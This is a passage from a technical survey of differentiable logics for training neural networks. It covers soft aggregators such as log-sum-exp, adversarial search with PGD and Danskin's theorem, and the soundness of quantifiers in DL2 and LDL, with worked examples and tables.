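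Their repair replaces each t by (1 − ε)t for a small ε before aggregation, which keeps every error at or above ε. For "and", which they compute as a product, they replace t by (1 − ε)t + ε, so the gradient no longer vanishes when both inputs are zero. This makes the logic slightly inaccurate, since "a and true" now has the value (1 − ε)a + ε instead of a. In their experiments, the repairs were an important step towards stable training.

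### Log-sum-exp

Log-sum-exp works directly on violation scores, positive or negative. With hardness p, the summed and averaged versions are

S_p = (1/p) log(e^(pv₁) + … + e^(pv_N))

A_p = S_p − (log N)/p

Both have the same weights, because (log N)/p does not depend on the scores:

w_i = e^(pv_i) / (e^(pv₁) + … + e^(pv_N))

The weights are positive, add up to 1, and favour the worst points more strongly as p grows. To see how far the values can be from the largest score M, note that the sum of exponentials contains the term e^(pM) and has N terms, none larger than that. It therefore lies between e^(pM) and N·e^(pM). Taking logarithms and dividing by p gives

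M ≤ S_p ≤ M + (log N)/p

M − (log N)/p ≤ A_p ≤ M

The summed version is least accurate when all scores are equal, and the averaged version is least accurate when one score is far above the rest. If S_p ≤ 0, every point in the batch satisfies the property. If A_p > 0, at least one point violates it. If A_p ≤ 0 < S_p, the two values don't determine whether any point in the batch violates the property.

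If 99 points have v = −1 and one has v = +1, their mean is −0.98, which hides the violation. The table shows the log-sum-exp values for the same batch. For comparison, the third column gives the summed version for a batch with all 100 points at −1.

| Hardness p | Summed | Summed, no violation | Averaged | Weight of the violating point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.67 | 3.61 | −0.94 | 6.9% |
| 2 | 1.52 | 1.30 | −0.79 | 35.5% |
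| 5 | 1.00 | −0.08 | 0.08 | 99.6% |
| 20 | 1.00 | −0.77 | 0.77 | almost 100% |

At p = 1, the summed version is positive with or without the violation, so its sign doesn't distinguish the two cases, and the averaged version misses the violation. The averaged version is positive when 99e^(−p) + e^p exceeds 100. Multiplying by e^p and factorising gives (e^p − 1)(e^p − 99) > 0, so p must exceed log 99, about 4.6. The summed version's false alarm disappears at almost the same hardness, p = log 100.

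As p increases, the gradient becomes useful well before A_p has the right sign. At p = 2 the violating point already has over a third of the weight, compared with 1% under the mean. A_p and S_p have the same gradient, so the choice between them matters only if something else depends on the value, as clipping does. At p = 1, max(A_p, 0) gives this batch no gradient despite the violation, while max(S_p, 0) still gives a gradient after every point satisfies the property.

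When p is very large, the weights can shift between points almost as abruptly as with max. At p = 1,000, two points whose scores differ by 0.01 have weights of 99.995% and 0.005%, and a small change in the network can swap those weights.

Quantitative Linear Logic, the logic of Flinkow and colleagues, uses the summed version for "and". Combining a score a with itself gives a + (log 2)/p instead of a. Combining scores pair by pair gives the same result as combining them all at once, so the total error over 100 scores is at most (log 100)/p, not 99 times (log 2)/p. With p = 5, as in their main experiments, and nine wrong classes to compare against the right one, the sum overstates the worst comparison by at most 0.44.

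Their "or" errs in the opposite direction, falling below the exact minimum by up to (log 2)/p. At p = 5, two alternatives that both fail with a score of 0.1 combine to −0.04, which counts as satisfied. A formula with both connectives can therefore err in either direction. Flinkow and colleagues list the lack of a proved bound between the soft loss and the exact property as a limitation.

### Three properties that cannot hold together

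Ideally, an operation ∘ that combines two scores would be idempotent, a ∘ a = a, so that repeating a condition does not change the result, and associative, (a ∘ b) ∘ c = a ∘ (b ∘ c), so that grouping does not matter. It would also have shadow-lifting, which means that improving any one condition improves the whole. *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (Varnai and Dimarogonas, 2020) introduced shadow-lifting for robots that learn from rewards. Min lacks this property, because a robot that improves at only one of two equally unfinished tasks gets the same reward as before. The paper's definition requires the derivative with respect to each score to be positive when all scores are equal and not zero.

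They show that no operation has all three properties. The proof is short if ∘ is strictly increasing in each score. Idempotence and associativity give

a ∘ (a ∘ b) = (a ∘ a) ∘ b = a ∘ b

So a ∘ (a ∘ b) = a ∘ b. Since a strictly increasing operation gives different results for different inputs, a ∘ b = b. The same argument applied to (a ∘ b) ∘ b gives a ∘ b = a. Any two scores a and b would then be equal, which is impossible.

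The original definition constrains the derivatives only where the scores are equal, but a similar argument works there. Let k be the derivative of a ∘ b with respect to b at b = a. Differentiating a ∘ (a ∘ b) = a ∘ b gives k² = k, so k = 1 if it is positive. The derivative with respect to the first score is also 1, so the two add up to 2. But raising both scores by h must raise the result by h, so the two derivatives of a differentiable operation must add up to 1.

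Idempotence and associativity mean that duplicates in a batch don't change its value. A batch with one violation and 99 equally good points therefore has the same value as one with 99 equal violations and one good point. This is correct for deciding whether "for all" holds, but it means that repairing 98 of the 99 violations during training doesn't change the value.

Each operator therefore gives up at least one property:

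| Operator for "and" | Idempotent | Associative | Shadow-lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel (min or max) | yes | yes | no |
| Łukasiewicz, Yager | no | yes | no |
| Product | no | yes | yes |
| DL2 (sum of violations) | no | yes | yes |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas | yes | no | yes |
| Summed log-sum-exp | within (log 2)/p | yes | yes |
| Averaged log-sum-exp, p-mean error | yes | no | yes |

In *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (2024), Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues checked the positive results in the first five rows with a proof assistant, a program that verifies every step of a proof. They found that an earlier pen-and-paper proof wrongly treated Yager's logic as sound, and that the original proof of shadow-lifting for Varnai and Dimarogonas's operator covered only one of two cases. Łukasiewicz logic is also unsound. In their version, the false statement 3 ≤ 1 has truth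 0.5, and "or" adds truth values up to a limit of 1, so "3 ≤ 1 or 3 ≤ 1" is fully true.

Shadow-lifting guarantees only that the derivatives are positive, and they can still be tiny. The product has this property, but with 100 points that all score 0.9, its derivative with respect to each score is only 0.00003. Varnai and Dimarogonas also prove that when all N scores are equal, any smooth, idempotent aggregator that ignores the order of its inputs has a derivative of exactly 1/N with respect to each score.

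The definition also says nothing about unequal scores, and their own operator can push in the wrong direction there. It works with satisfaction scores r_i = −v_i and takes a weighted average in which worse points count more. If the lowest score m is negative, the formula is

Σ m·e^((1+ν)u_i) / Σ e^(νu_i), where u_i = (r_i − m)/m

and ν plays the role of the hardness. For the batch with 99 points at v = −1 and one at +1, and ν = 3 as in their simulations, the combined violation is 0.83. The sign is right, as it always is with this operator. The violating point has weight 0.45, but the other 99 have a combined weight of −0.38. A training step would therefore make the satisfied points worse. If a change to the network lowers all 100 violation scores equally, the combined score improves at only 0.06 times that rate, whereas max and log-sum-exp improve at the full rate. Varnai and Dimarogonas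 acknowledge that the operator does not always increase with its inputs, and prove that their full list of requirements makes this unavoidable.

In a test on a simulated robot that had to keep returning to two nearby regions, the new shadow-lifting operator led to success 20–25% faster than min. But when the robot received no guidance towards the right route, min found a feasible solution in 84% of 25 runs and the new operator in 60%. This was one small task, so it doesn't settle which operator is better.

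The hardness ν moves the operator between the two kinds of logic. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) shows that the operator becomes min in the limit, where it gains associativity and loses shadow-lifting.

Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that no aggregator can be smooth everywhere, idempotent, and correct in sign for every batch. If one score is exactly 0 and the other condition holds by any margin, a continuous aggregator with the right sign must return 0. Its derivatives with respect to both scores must therefore be 0 at the point where both scores are 0. This contradicts idempotence, which requires the result to rise by h when both scores rise by h. Averaged log-sum-exp is smooth and idempotent, so it must sometimes have the wrong sign, as it did at p = 1.

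### From a batch to the whole region

A batch samples finitely many points from a region that has infinitely many, so an aggregator's value should converge as the batch size N grows, but many aggregators do not meet this requirement. Summed log-sum-exp equals the averaged version plus (log N)/p, so it grows without limit even if the property holds everywhere. DL2's sum of violations diverges whenever the violating region has positive volume. Products of truth values tend to 0 unless the property is completely true at nearly every point, and the Łukasiewicz and Yager operators reach 0 after finitely many points.

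The averaged forms survive because their sums become integrals. Varnai and Dimarogonas use this limit to define "always" over a continuous stretch of time. For points drawn uniformly from the region, averaged log-sum-exp tends to

A_p = (1/p) log E[e^(pv)]

where E denotes the average over the region. The largest sampled score also has a limit, the true maximum.

The error bound (log N)/p is useless for infinite N, but volume can replace the number of points. If v is at least m on a share ρ of the region, then E[e^(pv)] is at least ρ·e^(pm), so

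A_p ≥ m − log(1/ρ)/p

A violation that fills a tiny share of the region therefore needs a large p. The linear example shows how large. There v is the mean of d coordinates minus 0.5, and the coordinates are independent and uniform on [−1, 1]. With s = p/d, the average of e^(sx) for one coordinate is sinh(s)/s, where sinh(s) = (e^s − e^(−s))/2. Multiplying over the d coordinates gives

E[e^(pv)] = e^(−p/2) · (sinh(s)/s)^d

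A_p = −0.5 + (1/s) log(sinh(s)/s)

A_p is positive when log(sinh(s)/s) exceeds s/2, which happens from s ≈ 4.3. The hardness p must therefore exceed about 4.3 for one input, 22 for five and 3,400 for 784. At p = 5 and d = 784, A_p is −0.499, very close to the mean. For large s, A_p is close to 0.5 − log(2s)/s, so with 784 inputs it comes within 0.05 of the true maximum only when the hardness reaches about 84,000.

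Raising p does not help if the average is estimated from random samples. At p = 3,400, almost all of E[e^(pv)] comes from points whose coordinates have a mean of at least 0.74, and a uniform sample has a chance below 10^(−350) of being one of them. The largest score in a million samples is typically about −0.40. An estimate of A_p from a batch never exceeds the batch's largest score, so with a million samples it typically stays at or below about −0.40 for every p, while the true A_p is 0 at p = 3,400 and rises towards 0.5 as p increases.

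### Training between the average and the worst case

Rice and colleagues had the same problem estimating their norms, which apply the p-mean error formula to the loss ℓ over the ball, with q in place of p. To solve it, they draw points from a sequence of distributions that shift gradually towards high losses.

Let z(t) be the average of ℓ^t over the ball. The derivative of log z(t) with respect to t is the average of log ℓ over points drawn with density proportional to ℓ^t. Since z(0) = 1, integrating from t = 0 to t = q gives log z(q), and dividing by q gives the logarithm of the norm. So one can estimate the norm by drawing points as t rises evenly from 0 to q and taking the geometric mean of their losses. The first points are spread roughly uniformly over the ball, and later ones concentrate where the loss is high. Rice and colleagues draw the points with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which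 moves each point like a particle with momentum, pulls it towards higher loss along the gradient, and reflects it off the walls of the cube.

They compared this method, called path sampling, with 2,000 random samples per image on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Path sampling used 100 points with 20 gradient steps each. The table shows average losses over the test set, using the norm with q = 1,000.

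| Training method | Mean loss under random noise | Norm, random samples | Norm, path sampling | Loss found by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.043 | 0.268 | 4.456 | 11.649 |
| Random noise | 0.032 | 0.154 | 2.133 | 7.363 |
| PGD | 0.039 | 0.081 | 0.187 | 0.270 |

At q = 1,000, the norm of 2,000 losses is within 0.8% of the largest one, because 2,000^(1/1,000) is 1.008. For the standard network, the largest loss among 2,000 random points therefore averaged only about 0.27, while PGD found 11.6. The error came from the choice of points, not from using the norm in place of max. Path sampling's geometric mean cannot exceed the true maximum either, but with few points it can be above or below the norm.

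Random samples did much better on a region with few dimensions. Rice and colleagues also tested flips, small rotations, rescaling and cropping of CIFAR-10 images. With 500 random samples, the norm at q = 1,000 was 3.87 for a standard network. This was 69% of the highest loss found, compared with 2% for the digits.

They then trained networks on these norms, using about 50 loss evaluations per image with either method. With random samples, raising q from 1 to 10 roughly halved the loss under PGD, from 7.36 to 3.72, but raising q to 100 and 1,000 lowered the loss only to 3.49. The error bound predicts this small gain, because with 50 samples the norm at q = 100 is already within 4% of the largest sampled loss. Path sampling gave a higher loss than random sampling at q = 10 (5.01), but lower losses at q = 100 (2.61) and q = 1,000 (1.65). PGD training still gave a far lower loss, 0.27. On CIFAR-10,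 training with large q was difficult because of the number of samples needed for a reasonable estimate, and Rice and colleagues leave open how best to estimate the norm during training.

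## Worst-case search: when its gradient can be trusted

A worst-case search follows the gradient of the score towards a violation, so it can find violations too rare for random sampling to hit. For training, the search must find an input with a high score, and the gradient at that input must also move the weights in the right direction, which is much harder to guarantee.

### The search step by step

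On a max-norm ball of radius ε around x̂, projected gradient descent (PGD) works like this:

1. Draw a random starting point from the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of v with respect to the input, and move each coordinate by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises v.
3. Move any coordinate that has left the ball back to the nearest allowed value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.
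5. Restart from other random points, and keep the highest-scoring point of all.

Steps 2 and 3 together are

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓv(x_t)) )

where Π is the projection onto the ball. Raising v is the same as lowering −v, hence "descent" in the name. The random start matters for properties such as bounded output movement, because ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ has its lowest value at x̂ and gives no usable direction there.

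The step uses the sign of the gradient because the ball limits each coordinate separately. Near x, v changes by about g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d, where g is the gradient and δ the move. If no coordinate may move by more than α, this sum is largest when every coordinate moves by the full α in the direction of the sign of its g_i. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one such step from the centre, with α = ε. It finds the exact maximum if v is linear, but if v is curved, the gradient at the centre can point to the wrong corner, and networks trained only against FGSM can remain vulnerable to PGD.

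Steps of a fixed size can be too small to cross the region. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with 7 steps of 2 brightness levels in a ball of radius 8. Each pixel value can move at most 14 levels, but the ball is 16 levels wide. From a uniformly random start, about an eighth of the values stop short of the face they are moving toward, even if the gradient never changes sign. Larger steps cover the distance but can jump back and forth across a peak.

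AutoPGD, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, adjusts the step size as it runs. It starts with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the ball. At preset checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the score. It also halves the step size if it left it unchanged at the last checkpoint and has found no better point since. After halving, it continues from the best point so far. Each move adds three quarters of the new gradient step to a quarter of the previous move, which reduces the jumping. Flinkow and colleagues used AutoPGD in their experiments because the success of plain PGD depends strongly on its settings.

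### A lower bound that more effort can raise

The best score found is a lower bound on the greatest violation, even when the gradients are bad. More steps and restarts can raise this bound and so lower the share of inputs that seem robust. The table shows this for the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD.

| Attack | Steps | Starts | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
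| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

Each figure is an upper limit on the accuracy under the worst perturbations, and a better attack could lower it by an unknown amount.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images. The end points lay about as far apart as random points of the ball, yet their losses were nearly equal, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Each restart draws its starting point at random, so the sample-size formula for random sampling applies. It gives 95% confidence that the starting points leading to a much higher maximum fill less than 0.003% of the ball. This limits how easy such a maximum is to reach but not how high it is, and Mądry and colleagues accept that isolated higher maxima may exist.

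### What Danskin's theorem guarantees

A poor search gives a weak but valid lower bound on the worst-case loss, but the gradient it passes to the weights can be wrong.

Write g(θ, x) for the score at input x with weights θ, and M(θ) for its maximum over the ball B. Danskin's theorem requires that

- B is closed and bounded,
- g is continuous, and differentiable in θ for every x in B,
- the gradient ∇_θ g is continuous in θ and x together.

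Then M has a slope in every direction h of weight space:

M′(θ; h) = max over x in X*(θ) of h · ∇_θ g(θ, x)

Here X*(θ) is the set of inputs that attain the maximum. If there is only one, x*, then M is differentiable and its gradient is ∇_θ g(θ, x*). Changing the weights also moves x*, but close to the maximum this shift changes the score too little to affect the gradient. Training can therefore treat x* as a fixed example.

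Mądry and colleagues used this theorem to justify replacing each training image with the attacked version that PGD found and taking a normal training step on it. They also stated a corollary, that the gradient at any solution of the inner problem gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. They acknowledged that their networks don't meet the theorem's conditions. ReLU units, which output max(z, 0), and max-pooling units, which output the largest of several values, have kinks where the gradient jumps, and PGD finds only approximate maximisers. They defended using the gradients anyway with experiments in which the loss on attacked training images fell steadily. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also says that the theorem does not strictly apply but the training works in practice.

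The falling loss is weaker evidence than it seems because it is only the loss that PGD finds. It would also fall if the network just became harder to search.

### Kinks and unfinished searches

Kinks might seem harmless, because a random point almost never lies on one. But a maximum often does. Take the score

g(θ, x) = θ − 2|x − θ|

for x in [−1, 1] and θ between −1 and 1, which a small ReLU network can compute. The peak is always at x = θ and its height is θ, so M has slope 1 and training should lower θ. Just to the right of the peak, however, the derivative of g with respect to θ is 3, and just to the left it is −1. A search that ends a billionth to the left of the true worst input therefore sends θ the wrong way. With a smooth peak, such a near miss would give a nearly correct gradient.

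*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* gives a version of the theorem for functions with kinks, but it still requires at least one exact maximiser. Without one, the direction may be useless or zero. For example, the score θx on [0, 1], with θ positive, has its maximum at x = 1, where the derivative with respect to θ is 1. A search that stops at x = 0.3 gives a derivative of 0.3, so training goes in the right direction but more slowly. If the search stops at x = 0, the derivative is 0 and θ doesn't change. The direction can be wrong if the search settles on a different peak, as in the earlier example with peaks of height w and 1 − w.

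### Several equally bad points

The corollary can fail even when the search is perfect and the score has no kinks. Let

g(θ, x) = θ₁ + 2xθ₂

with x in [−1, 1], so that M(θ) = θ₁ + 2|θ₂|. This meets every condition of the theorem. At θ = (0, 0) all inputs score 0, so every input is a worst point. The gradient with respect to the weights at input x is (1, 2x).

Suppose the search returns x = 1. A step of size η against the gradient (1, 2) leads to θ = (−η, −2η). The score at x = 1 falls to −5η, but at x = −1 it rises to −η + 4η = 3η, so the maximum increases by 3η for any η > 0. Lowering θ₁ alone by η would have reduced the maximum by η.

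Danskin's formula gives the same answer. The slope in the direction −(1, 2) is the largest value of −(1 + 4x) over all the worst points, which is 3, at x = −1. The corollary uses only the point that the search returned. The same argument is sound when one also minimises over the inputs, as *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) does in its proof, because the slope is then the smallest value over the best points, and one point with a negative value is enough to make it negative.

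*Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi, 2023) gives a counterexample to the corollary. In it, a descent step using the gradient at an exact worst point raises the worst-case loss at any learning rate.

In the example above, the maximum after one step is η(4|x| − 1), so three quarters of the worst points give a step that raises it. But in training, the next step can undo the increase. At θ = (−η, −2η), the only worst point is x = −1, with gradient (1, −2), and a step against it leads to (−2η, 0). The maximum is then −2η, the same as after two steps on θ₁ alone.

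This recovery is typical of scores that are convex in the weights. For that case, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states a version of the theorem that allows ties. The gradient at any single maximiser is a subgradient of M, the slope of a plane that touches M at θ and never rises above it. A small enough step against a subgradient brings the weights closer to any given setting with a lower M, even if the step raises M. Neural network losses are not convex in the weights, so this guarantee does not apply to them.

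Exact ties are rare, but a near tie has the same effect when the step is large enough. With θ = (0, 0.001), the only worst point is x = 1 and the theorem gives a true gradient, but a step of 0.01 raises the maximum from 0.002 to 0.028. Training also tends to produce near ties, because it lowers the highest peak until another is level with it. The nearly equal peaks that Mądry and colleagues found are consistent with this.

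### A remedy and a reply

Latorre and colleagues propose a remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which collects several bad points and searches for a step that lowers the score at all of them. For a step of fixed length, the best direction is opposite to the shortest weighted average of the points' gradients. In the example, the gradients at x = 1 and x = −1 are (1, 2) and (1, −2). Their shortest weighted average is (1, 0), so DDi lowers θ₁ and leaves θ₂ unchanged. If the shortest weighted average is zero, no direction has a negative slope at all the collected points.

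On CIFAR-10, DDi raised robustness more stably than PGD, and faster early in training, for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (a rescaling of each layer's values across the batch). PGD training still did better for networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, a common combination, so the broken guarantee is not the main limit on PGD training of these networks. Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why PGD did better there.

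A later test on text classifiers was less favourable. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained film-review classifiers and attacked them with TextFooler, which replaces words. Accuracy under attack was 17.8% after standard training and 56.5% after DDi. But the DDi classifier was nearly 100% confident in almost every answer, so replacing a word hardly changed the predicted probabilities and the attack couldn't identify which replacements helped. The researchers then divided the DDi classifier's logits by a constant that restored realistic confidence and attacked this version. The resulting texts reduced the original DDi classifier's accuracy to 18.4%.

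They traced the overconfidence to a step in DDi that rescales the gradient to a fixed length. Adding that step to standard training had the same effect. Accuracy under attack rose to 47.2%, then fell to 18.8% once they corrected the confidence. Volkan Cevher is a co-author of both papers. The result concerns text, so it doesn't overturn the CIFAR-10 comparison, and it doesn't affect the counterexample. But it shows that a method for finding better training directions can seem to work because it blocks the attack.

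### Searching on a clipped loss

In the linear example with 784 inputs, where random sampling has almost no chance of finding a violation, PGD on v with signed steps of 0.1 typically finds one after six or seven steps and reaches the all-ones corner within 20. FGSM gets from the centre to the corner in one step. Without the sign, a step of 0.1 times the gradient would move each coordinate by only 0.00013.

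If the search maximises the clipped loss max(v, 0) instead, the gradient is zero wherever the property is satisfied, so a search that starts at such a point never moves. More steps make no difference, and restarts amount to random sampling.

The same fault is easy to overlook when there are few inputs. In the linear example with six inputs, violations fill 1.6% of the cube, so there is a 72% chance that at least one of 80 random starts lands on a violation.

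*DL2* (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019) translates t ≤ t′ into the clipped loss max(t − t′, 0), which for the property v ≤ 0 is max(v, 0). Its search avoids getting stuck where this loss is flat by minimising the loss of the negated property instead, which is max(−v, 0) apart from a penalty at exact equality. That function has a gradient wherever the property holds, and goes flat only once the search has found a violation. In the linear example, the search would stop just past the boundary, with a score below 0.1 instead of 0.5. The result is a counterexample but usually not the worst one, so Danskin's theorem doesn't cover the training step. The derivative with respect to b is still −1 there, so training would still move b in the right direction.

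Later work on several logics uses a different objective. The 2025 framework of Flinkow and colleagues maximises the property's own loss over the region, and the objective in their 2026 paper has the same form. For DL2, that loss is clipped at zero, so if the objective is used as written, the search cannot move from any starting point that satisfies the property, because the gradient there is zero.

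One result in the 2026 paper fits this explanation. The property only requires the correct class's score to stay above a threshold, so it contains no "and" or "or". The paper describes the two logics' comparisons as alike, but in its definitions DL2's comparison is clipped and that of Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL) is not, so the two losses differ only in clipping. On MNIST, networks trained with DL2 passed on 100.0% of test images when the attack used DL2's loss, but on only 62.7% when it used QLL's. The clipped attack therefore missed violations on more than a third of the images.

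Flinkow and colleagues argue that training needs what they call adversarially informative gradients. A property's gradient should shrink as the property becomes satisfied, so that training focuses on what still fails, but it should never vanish. QLL's gradient never vanishes, but it shrinks only for one condition relative to another. When two conditions are joined by "and", the log-sum-exp weight of one falls as it becomes better satisfied than the other, though never to zero. The weights always add up to 1, so the total doesn't shrink when both conditions hold by a wide margin. The gradient of a single comparison doesn't shrink at all.

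A softened clip, such as the softplus function (1/p) log(1 + e^(pv)), would meet both. Its derivative with respect to v is e^(pv)/(1 + e^(pv)), which is 0.08 at p = 5 and v = −0.5 and nearly 1 for a serious violation. Signed steps ignore the size of the gradient, so the search would move exactly as it does on v. If p is very large, though, computer arithmetic rounds the derivative to zero and the search is stuck again.

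Alternatively, the search and the training step can use different functions, as they do in the original DL2. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) recommends this for classifiers in general. Its attacker maximises the margin by which a wrong class beats the right one, while the trainer minimises an ordinary smooth loss at the point found. In the linear example, a search on v finds the all-ones corner, and the clipped loss at that corner gives b its full gradient of −1 until b reaches 1 and the property holds.

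## What has been proved about quantifiers in differentiable logics

A differentiable logic translates a logical formula into a real-valued function for use as a training loss. Researchers have proved several of these logics sound, meaning that a formula is true whenever its function takes the value that stands for "true". The quantifier "for all x in the ball" is the hard part of a robustness property, but most of the proofs cover only the formula that follows it.

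### DL2 keeps the quantifier outside the logic

DL2 builds formulas from comparisons between real-valued terms, such as network outputs and constants. Fischer and colleagues translate t ≤ t′ into the clipped loss max(t − t′, 0), "and" into addition, and "or" into multiplication. They push negations inwards to the comparisons, so "not (t ≤ t′)" becomes t′ < t. A sum of non-negative losses is zero only if every term is zero, and a product is zero if any factor is, so the loss of a formula is zero exactly when the formula holds. This theorem applies to formulas without quantifiers, at given inputs and weights.

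DL2 uses "for all" only in training, where it seeks weights θ that maximise the probability, over data points x, that φ(x, z, θ) holds for every z in a set. It searches for a counterexample by minimising the loss of "not φ", which by the theorem is zero exactly when z is a counterexample, and then adjusts θ to reduce the loss of φ at the z it found. A search that always found a counterexample when one existed would show whether φ holds for every z in the set, but DL2 searches with PGD, which can miss one.

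The condition that z lies in the ball is at first part of φ. One of Fischer and colleagues' examples is "if ‖x − z‖ ≤ ε, then the logit of class y exceeds δ". The loss of its negation is

max(‖x − z‖ − ε, 0) + max(logit_y(z) − δ, 0)

Minimizing the first term moves z into the ball, and minimizing the second lowers the logit. The two terms can differ greatly in size, and gradient methods then tend to reduce one but not the other. DL2 therefore separates out any condition that confines z to a convex set that is fast to project onto, such as a ball or a line segment. PGD enforces that condition by projection, and DL2 turns only the quantifier-free remainder into a loss.

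This "for all" can range over several inputs at once. For example, DL2 can train a network to satisfy a Lipschitz condition for every pair of points from two balls. DL2 also has a query language to search for an input that satisfies a formula, which amounts to "there exists". Neither form covers a quantifier nested inside another, as in "for every x there is a z".

### Leaving the region in the formula

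The linear example shows why the split matters. The region is the cube ‖x‖ ≤ 1 and the violation score is the mean of the coordinates minus b, with b = 0.5. As a single formula over all of space, the property is "‖x‖ > 1 or v(x) ≤ 0". With an exact minimum for "or", its violation score is

min(1 − ‖x‖, v(x))

If every coordinate equals t, this is min(1 − t, t − 0.5), which has its maximum, 0.25, at t = 0.75. No other point has a higher score, because the mean cannot exceed the largest coordinate. The sign is still correct, but the worst point has moved from the corner to the interior and the worst score has halved.

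DL2's product distorts the gradient more. Ignoring the penalty DL2 adds at exact equality, the loss along the same line is (1 − t)(t − b), with maximum ((1 − b)/2)². The derivative of this maximum with respect to b is −(1 − b)/2. At b = 0.5 this is −0.25, compared with −1 for the true maximum, and it shrinks to zero as b approaches 1, where the property holds.

DL2's published algorithm is unclear about this. Its search uses φ without the region condition, but its weight update uses the loss of all of φ. Taken literally, the update multiplies the violation by the point's distance from the edge of the ball, so a counterexample just inside the edge would give almost no gradient. The training objective in Affeldt and colleagues' 2024 paper leaves the region out of both steps.

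Random sampling has a different problem with the implication, which is automatically true outside the ball. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the samples come from the space of all 784-pixel images with pixel values between 0 and 1. The ball fills at most 0.2^784 of that space, about 10^(−548), so practically every sample satisfies the property whatever the network does. Even with five inputs, the ball fills at most 0.032% of the space, and 1,000 samples have at least a 72% chance of all missing it.

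### Quantifiers inside the language

Ślusarz and colleagues made quantifiers part of the formula language in their Logic of Differentiable Logics (LDL). A quantifier over a finite set, such as the 784 pixel positions, becomes a conjunction with one statement per member. For a quantifier over real numbers or vectors, they introduced a new definition. Each quantified variable has a probability density p(x), for instance that of the input images. Higher scores mean truer in LDL, so "for all" depends on the point x_min where the score g(x) of the formula's body is lowest. Its value is

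the limit, as γ → 0, of ∫ p(x) g(x) dx over the ball of radius γ around x_min

This "minimised expectation" is meant to average the score over a tiny neighbourhood of the worst point, but its definition omits the necessary division by the neighbourhood's probability. Densities in LDL never exceed 1, so if |g| is at most M near x_min, the integral over a max-norm ball of radius γ in d dimensions has absolute value at most M(2γ)^d. It therefore tends to 0 as the ball shrinks, whatever the formula.

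In LDL's version of DL2, 0 is the top value and means "true", and violations have negative scores. The linear example has its lowest score, −0.5, at the all-ones corner. The uniform density on the cube is 2^(−d), and the part of the small ball inside the cube has volume γ^d, so the integral lies between −0.5 · (γ/2)^d and 0. With two inputs and γ = 0.1, it is at least −0.00125. The integral goes to 0 as γ does, so the definition counts a violated property as true. In Gödel logic, 0 means false, so the same definition makes every "for all" false, even "for all x, x ≤ x".

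Dividing by the probability of the ball repairs the definition by making the result a weighted average of g near x_min. If g is continuous and every ball around x_min has positive probability, this average tends to g(x_min), the plain minimum, as the ball shrinks. Ślusarz and colleagues had considered the plain minimum and rejected it as less general than the expectation, but after the repair the two agree under these conditions. When three of them formalised LDL in a proof assistant with Affeldt and colleagues, they left quantifiers out instead of revising the definition. The experiments with LDL don't depend on the definition, because the code drew random samples instead of searching for the minimum.

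### What the soundness theorems cover

Ślusarz and colleagues state that Gödel logic, product logic and DL2 are sound for the language with quantifiers, meaning that any formula with the top value has a proof in LJ, a standard proof system for intuitionistic logic. This claim is false under the definition as printed. DL2 gives "for all real x, 1 ≤ x²" the value 0, which means true, although the statement fails at x = 0. Gödel logic gives "not (for all x, x ≤ x)" the value 1 − 0 = 1, so this false statement counts as true.

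Their proof, however, treats "for all" as a plain minimum. If the lowest truth value is 1, the highest possible, the body has truth 1 at every input. That step is correct, but the matching step for "there exists" needs some input to reach the highest value. Such an input always exists for a continuous score on a closed, bounded region, but may not exist for a score on the whole real line. For example, log(1 + e^x) is positive everywhere but tends to 0 as x decreases, so the truth value of "log(1 + e^x) = 0" gets arbitrarily close to 1, although no x makes it true.

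A later step in the proof matters more for neural networks. It concludes that if the body is true at every input, LJ can derive it with x left as a variable. But the arithmetic rules in this version of LJ compare only pairs of given real numbers, and infinitely many such comparisons do not make one finite proof. For a network on a continuous region, a verifier has to find a finite proof.

The converse also fails, because some provable formulas do not get the top value. For example, LJ proves "not (5 ≤ 3)", but the fuzzy comparison gives 5 ≤ 3 a truth of 1 − tanh 2, about 0.036, so its negation has truth 0.964. (Ślusarz and colleagues print 0.25 instead, which fits a different comparison formula but is also not 1.) For Varnai and Dimarogonas's logic, STL, Ślusarz and colleagues tried infinity as the value of "true". No comparison reaches infinity (3 ≤ 5 scores only 2, for example), so soundness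 then gives no information about comparisons.

### Two ways to write the same property

In ordinary logic, "for all x, A and B" means the same as "for all x, A, and for all x, B". A differentiable logic can assign different losses to these two statements. If a logic always assigns them the same loss, it has the property that Ślusarz and colleagues call quantifier commutativity. Of the six logics they compare, only Gödel logic has it.

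Let x range over [−1, 1], and let the two conditions have violation scores v₁ = x and v₂ = −x. Each condition fails on half the interval. The table gives the combined violation when "for all" is computed as the exact maximum.

| Rule for "and" | One "for all" around both conditions | A separate "for all" for each |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0 | 2 |
| Sum of clipped losses (DL2) | 1 | 2 |
| Summed log-sum-exp, p = 5 | 1.00 | 1.14 |
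| Maximum | 1 | 1 |

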